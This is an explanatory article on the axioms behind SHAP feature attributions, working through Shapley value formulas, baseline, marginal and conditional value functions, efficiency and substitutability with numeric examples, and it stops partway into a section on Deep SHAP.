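# The axioms behind SHAP values: efficiency, substitutability, additivity and the dummy property

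## How SHAP turns a prediction into a sum to be shared

A trained machine-learning model is a function that takes a list of numbers describing one case, called features, and returns another number, such as the probability that a loan applicant will default. Feature attribution explains one such output by giving each feature a number, its attribution, which measures how far that feature moved the prediction up or down. A feature that matters a great deal to a model on average may have had little effect on one applicant's score.

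*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which is among the most popular methods for this task. SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction for the case at hand and a base value, usually the model's average prediction, and divides it among the features. The rule for dividing it is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to split the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets a short list of requirements, or axioms, and the case for SHAP relies heavily on that proof.

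In a linear model f(x) = β0 + β1·x1 + … + βd·xd, the obvious attribution to feature i is βi·xi. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out that this implicitly compares the model's actual output with its output when xi is set to zero, and that zero may be an odd value to compare with, as it would be for a person's weight.

Interaction between features makes matters worse. Take the model

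f(x1, x2) = 10·x1 + 4·x2 + 6·x1·x2

and the input (1, 1), for which the output is 20. Compare it with the reference input (0, 0), for which the output is 0. There are 20 points to explain. Ten of them plainly come from feature 1 and four from feature 2, but the last six appear only when both features equal 1. Raise x1 first and the output climbs by 10; raise it after x2 and the output climbs by 16. Both numbers are correct answers to the question of what feature 1 did, and an attribution method has to settle on one number.

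### Coalitions, marginal contributions and the Shapley value

Cooperative game theory has a standard way of posing this problem. A cooperative game consists of a finite set N of n players and a rule v that assigns a number to every subset of them. Game theorists call the subsets coalitions, and v(S) stands for what the members of coalition S achieve without the others. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. The marginal contribution of employee i to coalition S is the extra profit that i brings when the members of S are already there:

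v(S ∪ i) − v(S)

The two-feature model becomes a game if the features are the players and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual value, 1, and the rest have their reference value, 0. Then v(∅) = 0, v(1) = 10, v(2) = 4 and v(12) = 20, where 12 means the coalition of features 1 and 2.

The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging over all possible orders. In each order, the players arrive one at a time, and each receives credit for its marginal contribution on arrival.

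| Order of arrival | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| 2, then 1 | 20 − 4 = 16 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Average | 13 | 7 |

So feature 1 gets 13 and feature 2 gets 7, which add up to 20. The averaging splits the six points of interaction equally, so 13 is 10 + 3 and 7 is 4 + 3. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the model x1·x2 with the same input and reference as above, where there is only interaction and each feature gets one half.

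In general, with n! orders π and Pre(i, π) for the set of players who arrive before i in the order π, the Shapley value of player i is

φi = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders π of [v(Pre(i, π) ∪ i) − v(Pre(i, π))]

Many orders repeat the same calculation, because a player's marginal contribution depends only on who has already arrived and not on the sequence in which they came. Collecting the repeats gives the form that most papers print:

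φi = Σ over all S ⊆ N without i of [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of players in S. Sarpong and Commey explain the weight by counting the orders in which the players before i are exactly the members of S. Those members come first, in any of |S|! sequences, followed by i and then the remaining n − |S| − 1 players, in any of (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. The product of these two factorials, divided by n!, is the probability that a random order puts exactly S before i.

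With two players, both weights equal 1/2, so the formula gives ½·10 + ½·16 = 13 for feature 1 and ½·4 + ½·10 = 7 for feature 2. With three players, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two coalitions with one other player has weight 1/6, and the coalition of both other players has weight 1/3. Each coalition size therefore has a total weight of 1/3. With n players, each size has a total weight of 1/n, divided equally among the coalitions of that size.

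The sum runs over every coalition, and n players form 2ⁿ coalitions. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features, which already form about a million coalitions. Beyond that, software usually estimates the average, for instance by drawing orders at random, or uses the structure of a particular kind of model. The axioms concern the exact values, so approximation error is a separate matter.

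Game theorists usually set v(∅) to zero, since a company with no employees earns nothing. In SHAP, v(∅) is the base value, the model's average prediction when nothing is known about the case, and it is rarely zero. The Shapley formula uses only differences of v, so subtracting the base value from every coalition's value changes no attribution.

### A model does not come with a game

An employee can stay at home, but a feature can't be left out in the same way, because the function f(x1, x2) returns nothing until both slots contain a number. The example above filled the empty slot with the reference value 0, a choice that nothing in the model dictates. One of Chen and colleagues' headings states that machine-learning models are not coalitional games. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe the available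 ingredients as a model, a data distribution and an input. To apply Shapley values, we have to build v from these.

One way is to train a separate model for every subset of the features, so that missing features are left out of the model entirely. Lundberg and Lee describe an older technique, Shapley regression values, that does this for linear models. It requires training 2ⁿ models, and its attributions describe all of them together rather than the one in use. The alternatives keep only the model in use and supply values for the missing features. Most of the literature uses one of three ways to choose those values. In the formulas below, x is the input to explain, S̄ is the set of features outside S, and X is a random case drawn from the data.

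The baseline value function puts the values of one fixed reference input r into the slots of the absent features:

v(S) = f(x_S, r_S̄)

Replacing absent features with their values in a fixed reference r takes one call to the model for each coalition and requires no knowledge of the data, but the attributions can then depend on how a feature is coded. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with height, weight and gender as features and an all-zeros reference. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data set codes male as 0 and −10 if it codes male as 1, even though the two models are equivalent and make the same prediction for him. Using the average of each feature as the reference fixes this for linear models, but it compares him with someone who is part male and part female.

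The marginal value function averages over many references instead. It draws the absent features from their overall distribution, whatever the values of the features in S:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)]

As Chen and colleagues note, the resulting attributions equal the average of the baseline attributions over references drawn from the data.

The conditional value function also averages, but only over cases that agree with x on the features in S:

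v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

This is the best guess, measured by squared error, that an observer could make of the model's output after seeing only the features in S. The observer may use those features as evidence about the others.

Suppose that both features in the example take only the values 0 and 1, with probability 0.4 each for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 0.1 each for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each feature is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two agree in 80% of cases. The three versions give different results for v(1), the value of knowing that x1 = 1. The baseline version with reference (0, 0) gives f(1, 0) = 10. The marginal version lets x2 be 0 or 1 with equal probability and gives ½·10 + ½·20 = 15. The conditional version uses the fact that x2 = 1 in 80% of the cases with x1 = 1 and gives 0.2·10 + 0.8·20 = 18.

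The names are a nuisance, because almost every group of researchers has coined its own.

| Value function | How it fills absent features | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | values of one reference input | BShap, single-reference game |
| Marginal | draws from the overall distribution | interventional, RBShap (random baseline) |
| Conditional | draws from the distribution given the known features | observational, CES (conditional expectations Shapley) |

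Yeh and colleagues also distinguish on-manifold value functions, such as the conditional version, which stick to realistic inputs, from off-manifold ones, which include the baseline and marginal versions. The baseline and marginal versions can both combine one feature's actual value with a value of another feature that never occurs with it in the data.

The choice of value function can change a feature's credit more than tenfold. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) invented a hiring system for a moving company that recommends applicants only if they are male and good at lifting. For one applicant who is both, they computed exact Shapley values, free of sampling error, under several published methods. The credit for being male was 0.028 with the conditional value function, 0.05 with the marginal one, and 0.375 with a method that draws absent features uniformly from all possible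 values.

### What Lundberg and Lee defined and what they approximated

Shapley values were used in machine learning before SHAP. Besides Shapley regression values, Lundberg and Lee list Shapley sampling values, which replace retraining with averages over the training data, and Quantitative Input Influence, a framework with a nearly identical sampling scheme that was developed independently. Their contribution was to group these methods with three others developed without game theory, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction. All six explain an output as a base value plus one number per feature. Lundberg and Lee then stated three properties of their own, local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and a theorem that only Shapley values satisfy all three within this class.

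"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" uses a conditional value function for the game. It defines SHAP values as the Shapley values of E[f(z) | z_S], the expected output given the features in S. The base value is E[f(z)], the expected output when no feature is known. Exact computation is hard because conditional expectations require the distribution of any group of features given any other group, which a data set rarely provides in usable form. The paper therefore offers two optional simplifying assumptions. The first is that the features are independent, so the known ones carry no information about the absent ones and the conditional expectation reduces to the marginal one. The second is that the model is also linear, so averaging the outputs is the same as averaging the inputs, and each absent feature can be replaced by its mean. Under both assumptions, the attribution for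 feature i is wi·(xi − E[xi]), where wi is the feature's weight in the model.

The first assumption turns the conditional value function into the marginal one, and the second turns that into a baseline value function with the mean as its reference. In the example, the two features are correlated and the model has an interaction term, so it shows what each step does when its assumption is false. The last row repeats the reference (0, 0) for comparison.

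| Value function | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 9.4 | 18 | 16.8 | 20 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Marginal | 9.4 | 15 | 12 | 20 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Baseline, reference (½, ½) | 8.5 | 15 | 12 | 20 | 7.25 | 4.25 |
| Baseline, reference (0, 0) | 0 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 13 | 7 |

The model and the prediction are the same in every row. The conditional value function gives the two features the most similar attributions because each is good evidence about the other, so an observer who knows either one can already guess an output near 20. The marginal row also provides a check on the averaging result mentioned earlier. The baseline attributions of feature 1 against the references (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 13, 16, 0 and 0, and weighting these by 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 gives 5.2 + 1.6 = 6.8.

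Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) prove in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the conditional and marginal versions coincide when the features are independent. Real features are seldom independent. Age is correlated with income, for example, and height with weight. The definition of SHAP and its best-known approximation therefore measure different things on most data sets, and a chart labeled "SHAP value" may show either.

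### Four axioms with several names

The axioms behind the Shapley value are statements about games. Efficiency requires the attributions of all players to sum to v(N) − v(∅). Substitutability requires two players to get equal attributions if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them. Additivity requires a player's attribution in the sum of two games to equal the sum of its attributions in the two games. The null-player axiom requires an attribution of zero for a player whose marginal contribution to every coalition is zero.

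Most authors call substitutability "symmetry", and *Advances in Value Theory* gives "equal treatment" as another name. The word "substitutes" comes from game theory. In *Socially acceptable values for cooperative tu games*, Driessen and Radzik call players i and j substitutes if v(S ∪ i) = v(S ∪ j) for every coalition S that contains neither. Their substitution property requires substitutes to receive the same payoff. They use "symmetry" for a slightly different requirement, that if the players exchange names, their payoffs move with the names. Symmetry implies the substitution property. If two substitutes exchange names, every coalition's value stays the same, so the game and its payoffs don't change. But symmetry also requires the two players' payoffs to swap, so those payoffs must be equal.

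"Dummy" is easier to misread, because its meanings are not equivalent. Merrick and Taly use it for a player who never contributes anything, which is the null player. In *A Measure of Synergy in Coalitions*, Rahwan, Michalak and Wooldridge (2014) define a null player as one that adds nothing to any coalition, and a dummy player as one that adds exactly its stand-alone value v(i) to every coalition. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), a machine-learning paper, follows the same usage, with the dummy player getting v(i) and the null player getting 0. If the example model lost its interaction term and became 10·x1 + 4·x2, both of its features would be dummies in this sense, with attributions of 10 and 4 against the reference (0, 0), but neither would be a null player.

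Sundararajan and Najmi define "dummy" differently, in terms of f rather than coalitions. A feature is a dummy if changing its value never changes the output of f, whatever values the other features have. Yeh and colleagues add a variant that also requires the data distribution to be insensitive to the feature. A reader cannot judge the claim "SHAP satisfies the dummy axiom" without knowing which condition its author meant. It helps to keep "null player" for the condition on v and to call a feature "unused" if it never affects f. The dummy property then requires every unused feature to get an attribution of zero.

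### Properties of the game and properties of the model

The confusion over "dummy" stems from a distinction that affects all four axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that a Shapley explanation involves two functions: the model f, whose output someone wants explained, and the set function v, from which the formula computes the attributions. Shapley's axioms concern v and apply to a game that is already defined, as it is when the players are employees and the accounts record the profit. People who read explanations want to know about f, such as whether the model uses a feature or treats two features alike. They can learn this from an axiom about v only if v was constructed in a way that preserves the relevant fact about f.

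Yeh and colleagues make this precise by sorting the requirements into three groups. Under the first, if the model f has some property, the game v must have a matching one. The second group, Shapley's axioms, relates the game to the attributions. The third relates the model directly to the attributions and contains the guarantees that users care about. They prove that the first two groups together imply the third. For example, if the output of f never depends on feature i, then a suitable value function has v(S ∪ i) = v(S) for every S. Feature i is therefore a null player, so its Shapley value is zero.

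With the baseline value function, a feature that the model ignores is always a null player, because v(S ∪ i) and v(S) are outputs of f at two inputs that differ only in feature i. With the conditional value function, an ignored feature may not be a null player, so it can receive credit even though the null-player axiom holds. A feature that the model uses can also receive zero attribution. In the example, feature 1 has a coefficient of 10, but against the reference (1, 0) it is a null player with an attribution of zero, because its actual value and its reference value are both 1.

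Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the axioms hold for the conditional game but have no natural interpretation there. That seems too harsh. The conditional v(S) has a clear meaning as an observer's best guess, and a null player is a feature that never improves the guess, whichever other features the observer has already seen. Whether a feature is null in this sense depends on both the model and the data, so it is a different question from whether f responds to the feature, but it may be the one someone wants answered.

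## Efficiency, or why SHAP values add up to the prediction

Efficiency, the first of the four axioms, is a condition on the sum of the attributions:

φ1 + φ2 + … + φn = v(N) − v(∅)

Since v(N) is the prediction f(x), the base value plus all the attributions equals the prediction. Economists call a division efficient if it wastes nothing, meaning the players share out everything they earned together. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and Sarpong and Commey give "completeness" as another name for it.

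To prove that Shapley values have this property, take any order of arrival, i1, i2, …, in, and add up the credits:

[v(i1) − v(∅)] + [v(i1, i2) − v(i1)] + … + [v(N) − v(N without in)]

In the sum of credits for one order, every value except v(∅) and v(N) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to v(N) − v(∅). This total is the same for every order, so the average credits add up to it too. In the two-feature example with reference (0, 0), features 1 and 2 get 10 and 10 if feature 1 arrives first, and 16 and 4 if feature 2 does. Their averages are 13 and 7, which add up to 20, as the credits in each order do.

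This argument doesn't depend on the orders being equally likely. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, note that any probability distribution over the orders produces an efficient division. If feature 1 arrived first with probability 0.9, it would get 0.9·10 + 0.1·16 = 10.6 and feature 2 would get 9.4, which still add up to 20. The other axioms are needed because efficiency fixes only the total, not how it is split between the features.

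### The total depends on the base value and the scale

The attributions add up to the prediction minus the base value, which is easy to forget when a chart shows only the attributions. The example model predicts 20 for the input (1, 1), but the attributions total 20 only against the reference (0, 0), where the output is 0. Against (1, 0), where the output is 10, they total 10, and feature 2 receives all of it. With the marginal value function, the base value is the average prediction, 9.4, and the attributions total 10.6.

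For the input (0, 1), the same model predicts 4, which is below average, so the attributions must total −5.4. The marginal value function gives −7.7 to feature 1 and 2.3 to feature 2. If a prediction equals the base value, its attributions sum to zero, however large they are individually.

The output scale also matters. Many classifiers compute log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert them into a probability p at the end. SHAP's documentation for tree models warns that, by default, SHAP explains the log-odds of a classifier built with the XGBoost library, so the attributions do not add up to the probability that the user sees. Suppose the log-odds are 6·x1 + 2·x2, the input is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0).

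| Scale | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Probability | 0.5000 | 0.9975 | 0.8808 | 0.9997 | 0.3082 | 0.1915 | 0.4997 |

Feature 1 gets three times as much credit as feature 2 on the log-odds scale, but only 1.6 times as much on the probability scale. Either feature alone brings the probability close to 1, so their contributions to the increase of about 0.5 overlap. To get a probability from log-odds attributions, one has to add them to the base value first and then convert the total. Converting 6 and 2 separately gives 0.998 and 0.881, and the sum of those has no useful meaning.

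The base value also depends on whether predictions are averaged before or after they are converted from probabilities to log-odds. Take two background cases with log-odds of −4 and 0. Their average is −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12. But their probabilities are 0.018 and 0.5, which average 0.26, or −1.05 in log-odds. SHAP's KernelExplainer, which works with any model, has an option that averages the probabilities first and then reports attributions in log-odds. Two log-odds explanations of the same prediction can therefore both add up correctly but have different base values.

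### Two meanings of "additive"

The "additive" in SHapley Additive exPlanations refers to the sum that makes up one prediction. Lundberg and Lee define an additive feature attribution method as one whose explanation is itself a small model,

g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φn·zn

in which zi is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. This form alone does not guarantee that the sum is right. LIME has it too, but its usual settings can produce a total that differs from the prediction. Local accuracy is the further requirement that g equal f(x) when every zi is 1.

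Shapley's additivity axiom concerns sums of games. The "check_additivity" option in SHAP's tree explainer is confusingly named, because it tests for efficiency, that is, whether the attributions sum to the model's output.

The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value, satisfies Shapley's additivity axiom but not efficiency. It averages a player's marginal contributions with equal weight for every coalition. For the model x1·x2·x3 with input (1, 1, 1) and reference (0, 0, 0), each feature adds 1 to the coalition of the other two and nothing to the remaining three coalitions. Each feature's Banzhaf value is therefore 1/4, and the three values total 3/4, although the prediction is 1. The Shapley values are 1/3 each. According to *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), the Banzhaf value often ranks features much as the Shapley value does and has computational advantages for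 tree models.

Even when efficiency holds, g is guaranteed to match the model only when all features are present or all are absent. In the two-feature example, g gives 13 for feature 1 alone, while the model gives 10. Removing feature 1 from the full input lowers the model's output by 16, from 20 to 4, rather than by 13.

### Why every value function and most estimators keep the total

The baseline, marginal and conditional value functions differ in how they fill in absent features. When all features are present there is nothing to fill in, so v(N) = f(x) in all three. The marginal and conditional versions also have the same base value, the average prediction, so their attributions have the same total.

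Il Idrissi and colleagues give an example in which the difference between them is visible in a formula. The model is x1 + x2 + x1·x2, and both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. With the conditional value function, the attribution of feature 1 is

φ1 = x1 + x1·x2/2 + (ρ/2)·(x1 + x1² − x2 − x2² − 1)

and that of feature 2 is the same with the roles exchanged. For the input (2, 0), independent features would get 2 and 0. At a correlation of 0.5 they get 3.25 and −1.75. The total, 1.5, is correct, since the prediction is 2 and the average prediction is now 0.5. Feature 2 is at its average value and still receives a large negative attribution, because its ordinary value is evidence against the high value of feature 1. A correct sum gives no hint of whether that is the kind of credit the reader had in mind.

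The total can be exact even when the individual attributions are only estimates. If software draws some orders at random and credits every feature along each one, the credits in each order telescope to the exact total, so their averages add up to it too. For this reason, according to SHAP's *Permutation explainer* notebook, the total is exact however few times the software runs the model. The method goes through each random order forward and then in reverse. According to SHAP's reference page for the method, doing this once gives exact attributions if the model has no interactions among three or more features. In the two-feature example, the forward and reverse orders are the only two possible.

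Efficiency is no longer guaranteed if each feature has its own sample of orders, as in the older Shapley sampling values. Suppose there are two features, and the sample for each contains only the order in which that feature arrives first. The estimates are 10 and 4, which add up to 14, six points less than they should.

KernelSHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee proposed for arbitrary models, gets the total right by another route. It finds the attributions by regression, choosing the φi that bring g(z) as close as possible to v for a large number of coalitions. The weights in this regression are infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so that g has to match v exactly at both. In practice, the software imposes these two matches as constraints. In the example the regression minimizes

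½·(10 − φ1)² + ½·(4 − φ2)², subject to φ1 + φ2 = 20

Without the efficiency constraint, the two features would get 10 and 4. The constraint adds six points to the total, and splitting them equally increases the error least, which gives the Shapley values 13 and 7.

### What a share of the total means

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, see little reason to expect importance to add up, especially when features interact. They ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a feature whose value is ten times another's is ten times as important. They also object that the axioms refer to every subset of the features, although most subsets give poor predictions and there is little reason to care how an importance measure behaves on those. Correlation between features distorts the results, and accurate estimates may require refitting a model thousands of times.

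These two statisticians write about global importance, which is how much a feature helps to predict the outcome across a whole population. Some of their complaints apply less to SHAP, because it doesn't refit the model and its attributions have the units of the model's output. If a model predicts house prices in thousands of dollars, a SHAP value of 7.2 is $7,200 of the gap between this house's predicted price and the base value. The individual share is still hard to interpret, though. The 13 points of feature 1 are not the effect of any change one could make to the input, since the actual effects are 10 and 16.

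The ratio between two features' SHAP values depends on the value function and the scale. In the two-feature example, feature 1 has 1.9 times the credit of feature 2 against the reference (0, 0), 1.8 times with the marginal value function and 1.3 times with the conditional one. Changing from log-odds to probability reduced another ratio from 3 to 1.6. A sentence such as "income mattered twice as much as age" therefore has no definite meaning without a stated value function and scale.

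Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer a variant of LOCO (Leave Out COvariates), which measures how much the prediction error grows when one drops a feature and refits the model. This quantity is clear, but the scores do not add up to the features' joint importance. If one feature drives the outcome and the data contain several exact copies of it, dropping any single copy does not increase the error, so LOCO in its basic form gives all of them zero. The Shapley value divides the joint importance among the copies. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider that misleading too, because each share becomes tiny when there are many copies, but the shares still add up to the joint importance.

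### WeightedSHAP and the case for giving up the total

Some users want only a ranking of the features. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, observe that multiplying all Shapley values by the same positive number breaks efficiency but leaves the ranking unchanged. Efficiency also forces the Shapley value to give every coalition size the same total weight, 1/n. Without the axiom, coalition sizes can be weighted differently, which can change the ranking.

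If a rule averages a feature's marginal contributions within each coalition size and then combines the averages with weights w0, w1, …, wn−1, efficiency forces those weights to be equal. In a game whose value is 0 with k or fewer players and 1 with more, a player adds 1 to a coalition of exactly k others and 0 to every other coalition, so each of the n players gets wk. Efficiency requires these shares to sum to 1, so wk = 1/n, and the same holds for every k. Game theorists call rules of this kind semivalues. They include the Shapley and Banzhaf values, and *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) describes the Shapley value as the only efficient semivalue.

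Kwon and Zou judge a ranking of features by how quickly the top features reveal the prediction. They show an observer the features one at a time, starting with the largest attribution in absolute value, and after each one record the distance between the observer's best guess and the actual prediction. The sum of these distances is the area under the prediction recovery error curve (AUP), and a lower AUP means a better ranking.

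By this standard, the Shapley value can fail with only two features. One of their settings has the model 1.5·x1 + x2 and normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.6. For the input (1, −2), the prediction is −0.5. Someone who knows only x1 would guess 2.1, an error of 2.6, and someone who knows only x2 would guess −3.8, an error of 3.3. Feature 1 should therefore rank first, but the Shapley values are 2.7 and −3.2, which put feature 2 first by magnitude. When added last, the features contribute 3.3 and −2.6, which gives the ranking that Kwon and Zou want. It is debatable whether that ranking is better, because feature 2 moves the guess further from the average and the AUP penalizes it for overshooting.

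A feature's contribution when it is added last is hard to estimate if there are many features, so WeightedSHAP tries several weightings and keeps the one with the best score. Kwon and Zou first tested it on a linear model with 100 features, each pair correlated at 0.6, using 100 held-out cases.

| Method | AUP | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Last arrival only | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| Shapley value | 1.65 | 6.16 |
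| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

They then trained gradient-boosted tree models on four regression and four classification data sets. To make the data more like those found in practice, they tripled the number of features by adding artificial ones that were correlated with the real ones but had no direct link to the outcome. WeightedSHAP chose among 13 weightings, and each experiment ran 50 times. Its top features recovered the predictions faster than those of the Shapley value on all eight data sets. They also predicted the true outcomes better. On a data set about airfoil noise, the mean squared error fell to 0.53 with 10 features, which the Shapley ranking never matched. On credit-card fraud, 14 features gave an AUC of 0.995, where 1 means perfect separation of fraud from legitimate payments, and the Shapley ranking always stayed below that.

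The AUP results are less impressive than they look. WeightedSHAP picks the weights that minimize the AUP, and the Shapley weights are among its 13 candidates, so apart from estimation error its AUP cannot be higher than SHAP's. The results on true outcomes are better evidence, because the method did not optimize for them. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that researchers have no agreed measure of a good attribution. WeightedSHAP also chooses its weights separately for each prediction, so it is risky to compare a feature's attributions across predictions.

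### The case for a complete accounting

The two-feature test above shows that efficiency is more than a normalization, although *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a common view that it is just that, and redundant if only the ranking matters. The last-arrival contributions, 3.3 and −2.6, total 0.7, while the gap to explain is −0.5. Rescaling them to the right total means multiplying both by −0.71, which makes the feature that raised the prediction appear to have lowered it.

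Il Idrissi and colleagues take the opposite view from Kwon and Zou. They consider efficiency the one axiom that matters for explaining models, because it ties the attributions to the quantity being explained. They find the usual arguments for the other axioms weak in this setting. Their position is more convincing when people act on the numbers themselves. In *mSHAP*, Matthews and Hartman (2021) describe car insurance, where regulators must be able to check that prices do not discriminate unfairly. They consider it essential that the attributions add up to the model's predicted price, and they design their method for insurance models around this.

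Suppose a driver's predicted cost is $900 and the average is $500. In an efficient explanation, the features' contributions add up to the $400 difference, so a reader who sees only the five largest can work out the sum of the rest. With a method like WeightedSHAP, the contributions might total $250 or $600, and nobody could tell whether any were missing. But the regulator also needs the $400 to be divided correctly among the features, and efficiency doesn't guarantee that, because moving $100 from the driver's neighborhood to the driver's age would leave the total unchanged.

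## Substitutability, or when two features must get equal credit

Substitutability, the second axiom, restricts how the features can share the total. Its condition on two features i and j is

v(S ∪ i) = v(S ∪ j) for every S without i and j

If features i and j are substitutable, the axiom requires φi = φj. Lundberg and Lee leave the axiom off their list of properties because they consider it redundant, but Sundararajan and Najmi disagree that it is.

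To prove that Shapley values satisfy the axiom, take any order of arrival and swap i and j, leaving the other features in place. Suppose i came before j, and let S be the set of features before i. After the swap, S is the set before j. Feature i's credit in the old order is v(S ∪ i) − v(S) and feature j's credit in the new one is v(S ∪ j) − v(S), which are equal by assumption. If i came after j instead, let S be the set of features other than j that came before i. Then i arrives after S ∪ j in the old order, and j arrives after S ∪ i in the new one. Their credits are v(S ∪ i ∪ j) − v(S ∪ j) and v(S ∪ i ∪ j) − v(S ∪ i), which are equal by the same assumption. So i's credit in any order equals j's credit in the swapped order. Since the Shapley value gives both orders the same weight, i and j have the same average credit.

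Efficiency needed no such assumption about the weights. Substitutability can fail as soon as an order and its partner count differently.

The axiom explains why each feature gets 3 from the running example's interaction term, 6·x1·x2, when the reference is (0, 0). In a game consisting of only this term, either feature alone achieves 0, so the two are substitutes. They are not substitutes in the full model, since v(1) = 10 and v(2) = 4.

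With two features, the gap between the attributions is v(1) − v(2), which is why 13 and 7 differ by 6. With more features, φi − φj is a weighted average of the differences v(S ∪ i) − v(S ∪ j) over all coalitions S without i and j, so comparing the features on their own is not enough. In the model x1 + x2 + x1·x3, with all inputs 1 and all references 0, features 1 and 2 each add 1 to the empty coalition. But when feature 3 is already present, feature 1 adds 2 and feature 2 still adds 1. The attributions for features 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Equal attributions also don't prove that two features are substitutes, because positive and negative differences can cancel in the average.

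### Substitutes, equal roles and copies

The condition concerns v, not the formula of f or the data. Two features are not guaranteed equal credit just because exchanging their values never changes the output of f, or because they are copies of each other in the data. They can also be substitutes when neither is true. In the model x1 + x2, with input (3, 1) and reference (0, 0), exchanging the two values leaves the output unchanged, but the attributions are 3 and 1. In 2·x1 + x2, with input (1, 2) and the same reference, both features get 2 despite their different coefficients.

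The credit that copied features receive depends on the value function. Suppose that in the running example x2 always equals x1, and both are 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half. The input is again (1, 1).

| Value function | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Marginal | 10 | 15 | 12 | 20 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
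| Baseline, reference (0, 0) | 0 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 13 | 7 |

With the conditional value function, knowing either copy's value reveals the other's, so the copies are substitutes even if the model uses only one. The other two value functions fill in a missing copy without using the other's value, so the coefficients 10 and 4 still matter.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) explains that two features are substitutes in the conditional game if they carry identical information about the model's output, given any other features the observer might know. Usually this is because each feature determines the other, as with the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

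Sparse data can make features substitutes by accident. A simple way to estimate the conditional v(S) is to average the model's output over the training cases that match the input exactly on the features in S. If every value in the input is unique in the data, only the input itself matches, so v(S) = f(x) for every coalition except the empty one, and all features get the same attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on 442 diabetes patients. Its coefficient was 399 for body mass index and 4.9 for blood pressure, but they point out that a tiny amount of noise in the data would give all ten features identical attributions. Averaging over near matches avoids this, but the results then depend on how near a match has to be.

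### Equal roles in the model, unequal credit

Sundararajan and Najmi state their symmetry axiom for the model rather than the game. If f treats two features alike, and the two have the same value in the input and the same value in the reference, they should get equal attributions. The baseline value function satisfies this. Averaging over data need not, as their example f = x + y shows. The features are independent. Feature x is 2 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and y is 2 with probability q and 1 otherwise. The averages are therefore 1 + p and 1 + q, and for the input (2, 2) the game is

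- v(∅) = 2 + p + q
- v(x) = 3 + q
- v(y) = 3 + p
- v(x, y) = 4

Feature x adds 1 − p whether it arrives first or second, so its attribution is 1 − p. Likewise, y gets 1 − q. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, x gets 0.1 and y gets 0.9, though they have the same value and the same role in the formula. The features are independent, so correlation does not cause this difference, and the conditional and marginal value functions give the same answer.

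Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) disagree in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They observe that the game is not symmetric, because v(x) and v(y) differ, so Shapley's axiom does not apply. They also find the result sensible, because the value farther from its average does more to move the prediction away from the average prediction, and a value at its average does nothing. Their reading seems right for any method that explains a departure from the average. If x and y are a student's points on two exam questions, and 90% of the class got full marks on the first but only 10% on the second, the second question put this student ahead.

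Two features with equal roles get equal credit if they also have equal values in the input and the data distribution is symmetric in them, meaning that the joint probabilities stay the same when the features exchange values. These conditions make v(S ∪ i) = v(S ∪ j) for every S, in both the marginal and the conditional game. In the example, symmetry requires p = q.

### Deep SHAP and the placement of brackets

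An approximation can fail to give features equal credit even when the model, the input and the reference are all symmetric. Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed for neural networks, divides credit one layer at a time, starting at the output, instead of treating the network as a single function. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with x1·x2·x3, where all inputs are 1 and all references are 0. By symmetry, the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3.

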